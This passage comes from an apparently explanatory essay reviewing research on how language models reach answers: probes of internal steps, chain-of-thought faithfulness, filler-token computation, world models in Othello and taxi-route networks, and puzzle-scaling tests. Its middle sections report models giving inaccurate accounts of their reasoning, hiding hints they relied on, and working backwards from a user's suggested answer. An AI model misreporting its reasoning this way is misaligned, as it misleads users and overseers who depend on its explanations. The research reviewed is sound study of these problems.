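| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut depends heavily on its thoughts for arithmetic but hardly at all for path-finding, where researchers had seen a search in them. The version with mixed training stages did better at arithmetic without its thoughts than with them, but they still affected its output when present. When the researchers ran it on a different problem and restored only the thoughts from the original one, its output moved back towards the original answer. A model can have more than one way to reach an answer, so removing one shows only whether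 the others are enough.

Most of the findings that survive these objections rest on a specific predicted change. When researchers changed the model's representations, it answered "Sacramento" for Dallas and six legs for the web-spinning animal, which is hard to explain unless it uses the state and the animal. The researchers found those representations without fitting a map to the answers, so the objection by Sutter and colleagues has little force here. The result about Scala is secure because it relies on new facts and not on a reading of the network. The lookback experiments support a more detailed algorithm, but only for one kind of story. The evidence that QwQ-32B's changing representations help is real but modest. The search-like pattern in Coconut is no longer good evidence of a search.

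The surviving results refute the claim that language models always answer by matching a question to a stored answer, but they don't establish how often a model uses intermediate steps on an exam. Most of these experiments involve two or three short steps, and the questions are far easier than those on Humanity's Last Exam. On difficult problems, reasoning models write out much of their working, so the intermediate steps may be in the text as well as in the activations.

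## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

In the 2025 study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, Anthropic's researchers also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate the sum at about 92. Another uses a stored entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the model's answer. When the researchers asked how it had got that answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

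The network reached the right answer through intermediate variables, the rough size and the last digit, but its explanation was wrong. Both the explanation and the network's method combine the 6 with the 9, but the path that the researchers traced gets the tens by estimating, not by carrying. They suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. People explain sums by carrying, so a model trained on their explanations also describes carrying, however it adds. Other models may use methods even further from the one taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating these helices.

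Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer could have produced it, but the order doesn't guarantee that they did.

### Three relations between steps and answer

Take the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; what is A?" A model writes "B = 5, so A = 1 + 5" and then answers "6". The written steps could relate to the answer in three ways, each with its own test:

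- **They compute it.** The network reads the 5 that it has written and adds 1. If a researcher changes the 5 to a 4, the answer should become 5, and if the researcher deletes the steps, the model should do worse.
- **They follow an answer already fixed.** The network settles on 6 while it reads the problem and then writes a suitable explanation. A researcher should be able to read the 6 from the activations before the model writes anything.
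- **They give room for computation that their words do not describe.** Each extra token adds a position at which the network computes activations, and later positions can use these. A row of dots should then help about as much as the words.

If the answer stays at 6 after the written reasoning is edited, the model may have chosen it before writing the reasoning or worked it out in its activations along the way. Editing alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. An answer can also depend on its steps in several ways at once.

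### Cutting the steps short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter chat model that predates today's reasoning models. Using questions from eight multiple-choice exams, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer in one test, and inserted a mistake and let the model continue in another. One question says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it arrived at 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

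The effect of cutting varied a lot between exams. In this table, a dependence of 0 would mean that the model always gave the same answer no matter where the researchers cut:

| Exam | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Dependence on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
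| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

Writing out the steps changed more than 60% of the algebra answers but fewer than 10% of the answers on ARC Easy and two other school science exams. The logic questions show that answers can depend on the written steps without becoming much more accurate. The steps changed many answers there but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have led to about as many wrong answers as right ones.

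How much a model relies on its written steps seems to depend on how hard the task is for that model. On seven of the eight exams, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models relied on their steps less, and models of any given size relied on them less when the sums were easier.

If editing the written steps changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used them. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used them, because it could have corrected for an inserted mistake. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal process.

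### Answers that are ready before the working

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large, openly available reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a corrected version of MMLU and on GPQA Diamond. At many points in the written reasoning for each question, they tried to identify the model's eventual answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations so far, a prompt made the model stop and answer at once, and a second language model read the text so far and reported which option, if any, the reasoning had settled on.

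On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the working went on, where 0 means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, this mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller difference between the two benchmarks.

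In 215 of 522 examples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning on MMLU questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish. One of these questions was about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the model leaned towards one option until its 38th step, where it noted that the question concerned Python 3. The text and the probe's prediction then switched to another option at about the same time.

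A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, but this objection doesn't apply to the forced answers, which come from the model itself. It is less certain that the rest of the working served no purpose, because a model that is confident of its answer may still be checking it. Expressions of doubt or sudden realisation were about half as common per step in the confident workings as in the others, which suggests that they are not just stylistic.

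*Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports that they stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy, so even on this harder exam, about a third of the text came after the answer was practically settled.

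Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its MMLU score without the representations it needed for two-step questions, so the early answer to many MMLU questions probably came from recall.

### Sub-answers that appear during the writing

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, the source of the problem about A and B. They trained simple probes to read each variable from nine models' activations. Before Qwen2.5-7B had written anything, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best probe for A 17.9%. Once the model was writing its steps, both reached 100%, and a variable's value usually became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. When a problem included an equation for a variable C that the answer didn't require, no probe for C was right more than 44% of the time, so the model seems not to have worked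 out values it didn't need.

The researchers then copied activations from one problem into another. Copying activations from the written steps often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while copying them from the problem statement had little effect. Only the most recent relevant step mattered much. For example, when the model wrote "A = 6", it relied on "A = 1 + 5" and hardly at all on the original statement that B is 2 + 3.

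Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation, "at least in our controlled experimental settings". That qualification matters because each prompt contained three worked examples in exactly the required format. A model with 7 billion parameters can probably add 2 and 3 without writing anything down, yet it didn't reliably do the addition until it reached that step. So difficulty can't be the only factor in when a model does a calculation. Worked examples may also lead it to postpone each calculation until the format calls for it.

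### Dots in place of words

To test whether written steps help only by giving the network room for more computation, Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced the steps with dots. Accuracy was no better than with no steps at all. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that this result was specific to the models tested and not a limit of the architecture. It trained small transformers that learned to compute over dots, although they needed special training examples.

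Larger models have since acquired the ability without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations. The model got 31% right when it had to answer immediately and 61% when meaningless filler came between the question and the answer. Counting sequences and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question didn't help. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks, such as adding two recalled numbers (for example, the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon), where accuracy rose from 21% to 24%.

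The model did the calculation in its activations at the dots. When a question required adding two recalled numbers, the first number could be read from the activations early in the row of dots, the second later, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers could usually be read but the total couldn't, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

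Brauer and colleagues also copied the stored activations at the dots from one question to another. In questions that added a number to a single fact, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and to first place in 13% of cases. The activations at the dots therefore affect the answer, but it clearly depends on other parts of the model's computation too.

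A researcher could learn a lot about this calculation from the activations but nothing from the text. An automatic procedure, using a language model to interpret its output, recovered 82–94% of the intermediate values without being told what to look for.

### Steps from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested steps that look like reasoning but belong to another problem. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some learned from solutions alone. Others learned to write out the trace of a standard search procedure before the solution. The trace lists each square the procedure considers and the estimated distance to the goal. A third group learned from the same traces, shuffled so that each maze came with the trace of a different maze.

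The models trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for those trained on correct traces and 83.3% for those trained on shuffled traces. None of the traces the last group wrote was valid for its maze. On a different, cave-like kind of maze, one model trained on shuffled traces solved 95.4%, while its counterpart trained on correct traces solved 62.1%.

This shows that written steps can help for reasons other than what they say. Why they help is less clear. The network may compute the path in its activations while it writes irrelevant squares, much as DeepSeek V3 computes while it writes dots, or producing long traces may make training more effective. The researchers didn't examine the activations, but they found that accuracy dipped when only some of the training traces were shuffled, which suggests that the models benefit from consistent traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing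 Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) uses the same result to argue against describing such text as thought.

The result suggests that the written reasoning of language models trained on meaningful text could be irrelevant to their answers, but it doesn't show that it is. The researchers put irrelevant traces in the training data. The models trained on correct traces wrote an entirely valid trace for 97.7% of the mazes they solved.

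### Hints that the working leaves out

A model may compute an answer in its written steps and still leave out something that influenced it. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, for example that a professor favours a certain option, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it follows it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, as summarised by Brauer and colleagues, the rate at which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on was often below 20%, though much higher in some settings.

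Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 openly available reasoning models in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong option that a misleading hint pointed to. In 11.8% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its working nor its answer text. More often, it mentioned the hint only in its working, so someone who read only the answer text would have seen no mention of the hint in over half of all cases.

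These percentages depend on the judge. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of cases as faithful and another 82.6%. A model could also mention a hint, dismiss it and choose the hinted option anyway, so mentioning a hint doesn't amount to reporting its effect.

Anthropic's researchers traced one such influence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, by 5. The user said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to match. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it reached the right value whatever answer the user suggested.

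*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that steps can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It takes cases that hint tests class as unfaithful, replaces all the written reasoning with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how the same text could fail a hint test and pass this one. A hint might slightly bias many sentences, so that each looks reasonable but together they lead to the hinted option. The paper investigates this by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points. If so, the steps do produce the answer, but they don't explain why the model took those steps rather than others. The dispute is partly about the word "faithful", which one side uses for steps that the answer depends on and the other for steps that report everything important.

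*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) separates these two meanings by inserting a thought into the model's reasoning, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have used his name. The researchers check whether Einstein disappears from the answer and whether the model gives the inserted thought as the reason. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this.

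### When one pass is not enough

The network's structure explains the results on both easy and hard questions. Suppose a problem needs 100 operations, each of which uses the result of the one before and takes at least one layer. A network with 60 layers can't finish them before it writes its first token. Dots let the network do more operations in parallel, but they don't remove this limit, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at the same position or earlier ones. A calculation spread over a row of dots still passes through at most 60 layers. When the network writes down an intermediate result, the output of the last layer is fed back into the first, and the next 60 layers can build on it.

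The activations of DeepSeek V3 fit this account. Brauer and colleagues found that when dots took the place of written steps, the model's calculation resembled an ordinary single pass spread across more positions. When the model wrote out actual steps, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it.

If a problem needs more computation than a model can do in one forward pass, a model that works out the answer must do part of the work in the text. A written solution to a hard exam question is therefore better evidence that the written reasoning produced the answer than a solution to an easy one. On MMLU, a model may already have the answer when it writes that it needs to think. If a model fails a question when it must answer immediately but reliably solves it after a long working, the tokens it wrote were necessary for solving it.

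An exam can be hard without requiring many steps of reasoning. Nearly everyone may fail a question about an obscure fact, even though answering it takes only recall. A person's solution also doesn't show how many steps a model needs, because a network may do in parallel what a person does in sequence. When adding 36 and 59, for example, Claude worked out the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. Researchers therefore have to measure how much worse the model performs without its written steps.

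Written steps may describe the work incompletely even when the model needs them to reach the answer. Each token comes from a full pass through the network, which can involve many calculations that don't appear in the text. For example, a model may need the line "36 + 59 = 95" in a long solution, but that line leaves out the estimate near 92 that the network used to get the sum. The network can also use the positions of ordinary words for calculations unrelated to those words, as it does with filler dots.

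Training that rewards only the final answer does little to correct this. After Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further in this way, one model that had learned from correct traces solved 89% of mazes, up from 56%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. In another model, that share stayed near 98%.

When a model had to solve mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 88% to 52%, so harder problems don't always bring more accurate working. The test is strict, because one illegal move invalidates a whole trace, and longer traces have more chances to contain one. A solution may still have depended on most of the steps in a trace with one illegal move, but nearly half of the correct solutions to these harder mazes came with a trace that could not, as written,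 have led to them.

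## Whether the inner model covers the subject or only the exam

A network that uses Texas to get from Dallas to Austin has at least one piece of a model of American geography, but it may not represent which states border Texas. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a world model as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, and adds that it need not capture every aspect. Finding a world model in a network therefore doesn't show how much of the subject the model covers. A model that covers just enough for the exam would get the same score as a complete one.

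### A board that nobody described

The clearest example of a world model inside a network is Othello-GPT, which Beckmann and Queloz cite. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a later move is legal depends on discs that may have changed colour several times.

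Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

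They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A two-layer probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes were wrong about more than 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about up to 99.6% of squares, so the network does hold the information in a simple form.

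To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position. Its predictions from before the change would have averaged 2.68 errors on the same altered boards. The change worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, which can't have appeared in its training data. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations.

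The network relies less on its internal board near the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board. But changing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, so the network probably uses the board alongside some simpler rules.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 LessWrong post by jylin04 and colleagues for the finding that an Othello network relies on "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be a local rule like "if the opponent has just played C4 and already holds E4, then D4 is now the opponent's". Many of these rules could together produce the whole board, much as many partial rules produce the answer to a subtraction. The interventions still show that the network's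 predictions depend on the board, however the network computes it. But a board built from local rules will probably be wrong in positions that the rules don't cover.

### Two routes to the same crossing

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network knows the state of the board, because different boards can allow the same next moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, based a stronger test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. Let *L(s)* be the set of all continuations that are possible after a history *s*. Then

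*s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state ⇔ L(s₁) = L(s₂)*

as long as we count two states as different only if something that can happen in one of them can't happen in the other.

For example, a small city might have four streets running north–south and four running east–west, all two-way, with every trip starting at the south-west corner. The routes "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same crossing, so a driver can make the same moves after either one. If a network allows "east, east" after the first route but not after the second, it doesn't represent the two routes as ending in the same place.

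The route "north, east, east" ends one block east of where "north, east" ends. A driver can go in any of the four directions from either crossing, so a test of the next turn alone can't distinguish them. A test of the next two turns can, because "east, east" is possible from the first crossing but would leave the city from the second. A network that represents the map correctly must therefore allow "east, east" after "north, east" and reject it after "north, east, east".

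A network can do very well on single turns without tracking its position. In a city of 100 by 100 streets, a program that allowed every direction at every crossing would be completely right at 96% of them. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a version of Connect Four.

They turned the theorem into scores from 0 to 1, counting a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%. Compression measures how often the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. For histories that lead to different states, distinction precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and distinction recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

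### Taxi routes and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, which has 4,580 crossings on their map. They took the start and end points of real rides and generated routes between them as lists of directions. They trained three networks without giving them the map: one on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random wandering.

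All three did extremely well on ordinary tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were possible, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. The researchers then sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random possible one, as if the driver had met a detour, and let it continue. The last four columns show how many routes were still valid for different chances of a detour at each turn:

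| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes should contain one. About a third of the routes failed. A single detour therefore seems to have ruined most of the routes that contained one, although a driver with a map would only need to plan again from the new crossing. A linear probe could read the current crossing from this network's activations 91% of the time, but only on routes like those in the training data.

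To make the errors visible, the researchers generated 6,400 routes with the network trained on random wandering and drew a map on which those routes would be possible. Their program added false streets only when a route required them. The map has streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that heads east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. For comparison, the researchers drew another map from correct routes, to which they had added random errors at the same rate as the network's own. That map was much closer to the real one.

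The network may not contain anything like the impossible map. The false streets are the ones that would have to exist if the network were following one consistent map when it made its mistakes. The comparison shows that the mistakes aren't just random, but a network that had learned the streets and occasionally lost track of its position might also make such errors. The network must have learned a lot about Manhattan, because it still completed 97% of its routes with a detour at about half of its turns.

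Some of the scoring is also stricter than it looks. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations, and a single disagreement failed the pair. If each continuation had 50 turns, a disagreement on one turn in 2,000 would fail about half of the pairs. Distinction recall will be low for networks trained on shortest routes, because a good predictor of such routes should give almost no probability to a turn that leads away from the destination. The effect of detours is better evidence against these networks, since it doesn't depend on a threshold.

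The Othello network trained on random games passed the full test, scoring 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. Another Othello network, trained on championship games, scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced about one move in ten with another legal move, the championship network completed only 5% of games without an illegal move. Its low compression score may partly reflect sensible prediction, because experts play differently and earlier moves can help identify the player, just as they provided information about players' skill in Karvonen's chess network. But that wouldn't explain why the network makes illegal moves after some moves are replaced.

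In both domains, a network learned more about the rules from random data than from sensible behaviour. This fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which guarantees an accurate world model only for agents that succeed at a wide enough range of goals. Textbooks and worked solutions are probably more like championship games than random ones, because they mostly record steps that make progress.

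### From orbits to forces

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's laws in a network that predicts orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with laws that also apply to other problems. The researchers trained the network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with R² above 0.9999.

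They then trained the network further to output the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this is

*F = G m₁m₂ / r²*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After training on 9,000 systems with one planet each, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's outputs. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of which was Newton's. One was *F ∝* cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), in which distance makes no difference. When they replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and speeds, the search found Newton's law every time.

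Further training shows how a network generalises from a limited number of examples. If the network had been computing something like the force to predict orbits, it should have learned to output the force quite easily. Its failure is evidence that it wasn't computing anything like the force, but not proof, because further training may not use all the information a network contains. Success would also have been ambiguous, since enough further training can teach a network something new.

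The comparison was also somewhat unfair because the force depends on the planet's mass, which only the simple method was given. The network couldn't infer the mass from the planet's path, since a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data, after which only the distance changed. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong formula. But a search that has to fit poor predictions will return strange formulas, so we shouldn't read these as laws inside the network.

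In the same study, researchers gave models further training on Othello, with mixed results. One network trained to output the board often got squares wrong, yet the board it produced frequently allowed exactly the right next moves. The researchers suggest that it had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. However, when they trained a transformer to judge which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 96% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75% if it hadn't. Its knowledge of the game, even if incomplete, evidently carried over to a new question.

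It isn't clear why the orbit network did so much worse. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) takes this as its main question. The orbits themselves seem to contain enough information, since Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation from them, though its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

### Following shuffled cups

A network can solve a problem correctly by a method that few people would think to look for. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found such a method in language models they trained to follow a shell game. The models received a sequence of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and had to give the arrangement after each shuffle.

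Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two again, then the last two again. A person would follow the cups one swap at a time: BAC, BCA, CBA, CAB. We could instead combine the first two swaps into one instruction, "move the first cup to the end". The last two swaps combine into the same instruction. Following it twice is the same as moving the last cup to the front, which turns ABC into CAB. This method gives the right final arrangement without going through CBA, the arrangement after three swaps.

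Some of the models seemed to use this second method. In each layer, they combined neighbouring groups of shuffles, so the number of shuffles covered doubled from layer to layer. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ is 128, while a network that followed the cups one shuffle at a time would need 100 layers. Other models first worked out whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used grouping to find the right one. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step tracking in any model.

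Li and colleagues used probes and copied activations between sequences. Each method a model might use to solve the task should produce a different pattern of results across the layers, and the models' patterns matched the two kinds of grouping. The researchers point out that such a match is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the method, and that the real mechanism is probably more complicated.

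If researchers had looked only for the arrangement after each shuffle, one layer at a time, they might have concluded that the models didn't track the cups. The models' actual method was almost perfect on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, but accuracy fell steeply beyond that. Models that started with the even-or-odd shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences.

### From small networks to general models

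Most of these networks are small and learned a single task, so conclusions drawn from them may not hold for large language models. A general model was trained on explanations of Newton's laws and descriptions of Manhattan as well as examples of orbits and routes. It may model a subject better than a network trained only on examples, or it may be able to state a law that it doesn't use. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) suggests that larger models would probably track shuffles in a similar way, because size made little difference in the experiments. Li and colleagues' paper leaves open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

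Vafa and colleagues tested a few general models in both of their studies. In 2024, they gave models puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different lists of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, its answers about which further statements could be true often differed between the lists, and its compression score was only 0.21. The researchers tried five statements for each pair of lists and failed the pair if the answers differed on even one, so GPT-4 would get about this score if its answers differed on roughly a quarter of the statements.

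In 2025, researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with 10 of the 450 force values filled in, and asked for the rest without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models could presumably state Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied, or made errors in so much arithmetic. All three models are now out of date.

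*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) used a language model to simulate a phone's operating system, and tested newer models for the role by checking whether the same action always had the same effect. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to score at least 90% on both of the study's measures, and it gave exactly the same result for 93.3% of repeated actions. Consistency is related to compression, but a simulator that was wrong in the same way every time would also pass.

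*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asked several current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the rules of games as programs. Of 135 programs, 134 passed the researchers' checks of whether they worked, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. The most common error was adding structure that the reference didn't have. Some of these differences may be harmless. When five models all departed from the reference for the same game, the researchers thought the game could probably be described in several reasonable ways.

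A working program is therefore weak evidence that the model has described the right game, just as a valid next turn is weak evidence that a network knows the map. The program is also separate from the model's internal world model. A language model could write down the correct rules of a game and rely on something else when it plays, just as Claude described one method of addition and used another.

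## What success on new problems shows

A network that relies on shortcuts from familiar problems should do badly on unfamiliar ones, as the networks trained on shortest taxi routes did after a detour. Success on a new problem is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning than success on an old exam. If nobody knew the answer when developers collected the training data, the model can't have stored it.

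How much success on a new problem shows depends on what is new about it. If only the numbers are new, success shows only that the model did not remember the answer. If the examiner changes the rules, such as by asking for a sum in base 9, a method that works only under the usual rules should fail. An open problem in mathematics has no known answer, and often no known method for finding one.

### Arithmetic in base 9

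Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models of the time did fairly well and changed the assumptions behind them. One task was adding two-digit numbers. In base 10, 36 + 45 is 81. In base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, 6 + 5 leaves 2 and carries 1, so the answer is 82. A model with a general procedure should only need to carry at a different number, while one that has stored ordinary sums will answer 81. Other tasks involved chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and programs in "ThonPy", an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

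A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. To check this, the researchers asked much simpler questions about each rule, such as which number follows 38 in base 9 (the answer is 40).

GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. That seems right, though the size of a drop is hard to interpret, because a person who has used base 10 since childhood would also make more mistakes in base 9. The wrong answers would be more informative. An answer of 81 suggests that the model ignored the new base, while 83 suggests that it used the new base but made a mistake.

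These models are long out of date. The block puzzles in which "attack" meant "pick up" are a similar, more recent test, although they changed the words, not the rules. QwQ-32B's skill carried over only partly there too.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers can also keep the rules fixed and make the problem bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking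 blocks.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their token limits. Including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. The researchers concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

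Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen credits largely to the model Claude Opus, made several objections:

- **Some puzzles had no solution.** River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted these puzzles as failures. The objection is correct and removes those results. It doesn't affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, which have a solution in 11 moves.
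- **The answers were too long.** At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before 9 disks, and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.
- **The models knew the method.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the trial was small. Such programs are a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have recalled them. In any case, knowing the method wasn't the main obstacle, because the models also failed when the prompt supplied it.

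Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the first two objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from where the model had left off. The model still struggled at about 8 disks, so the length of a single answer can't have been the whole problem. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four.

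The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. The boat holds four, so one pair can take another across, come back and fetch the next. This keeps every actor with their own agent, and repeating it gets everyone across in 197 crossings. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

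A sudden collapse is also poor evidence of shallow reasoning. Suppose a model follows the right procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly with probability *p*. If its slips are independent, then

*P(no mistakes) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)*

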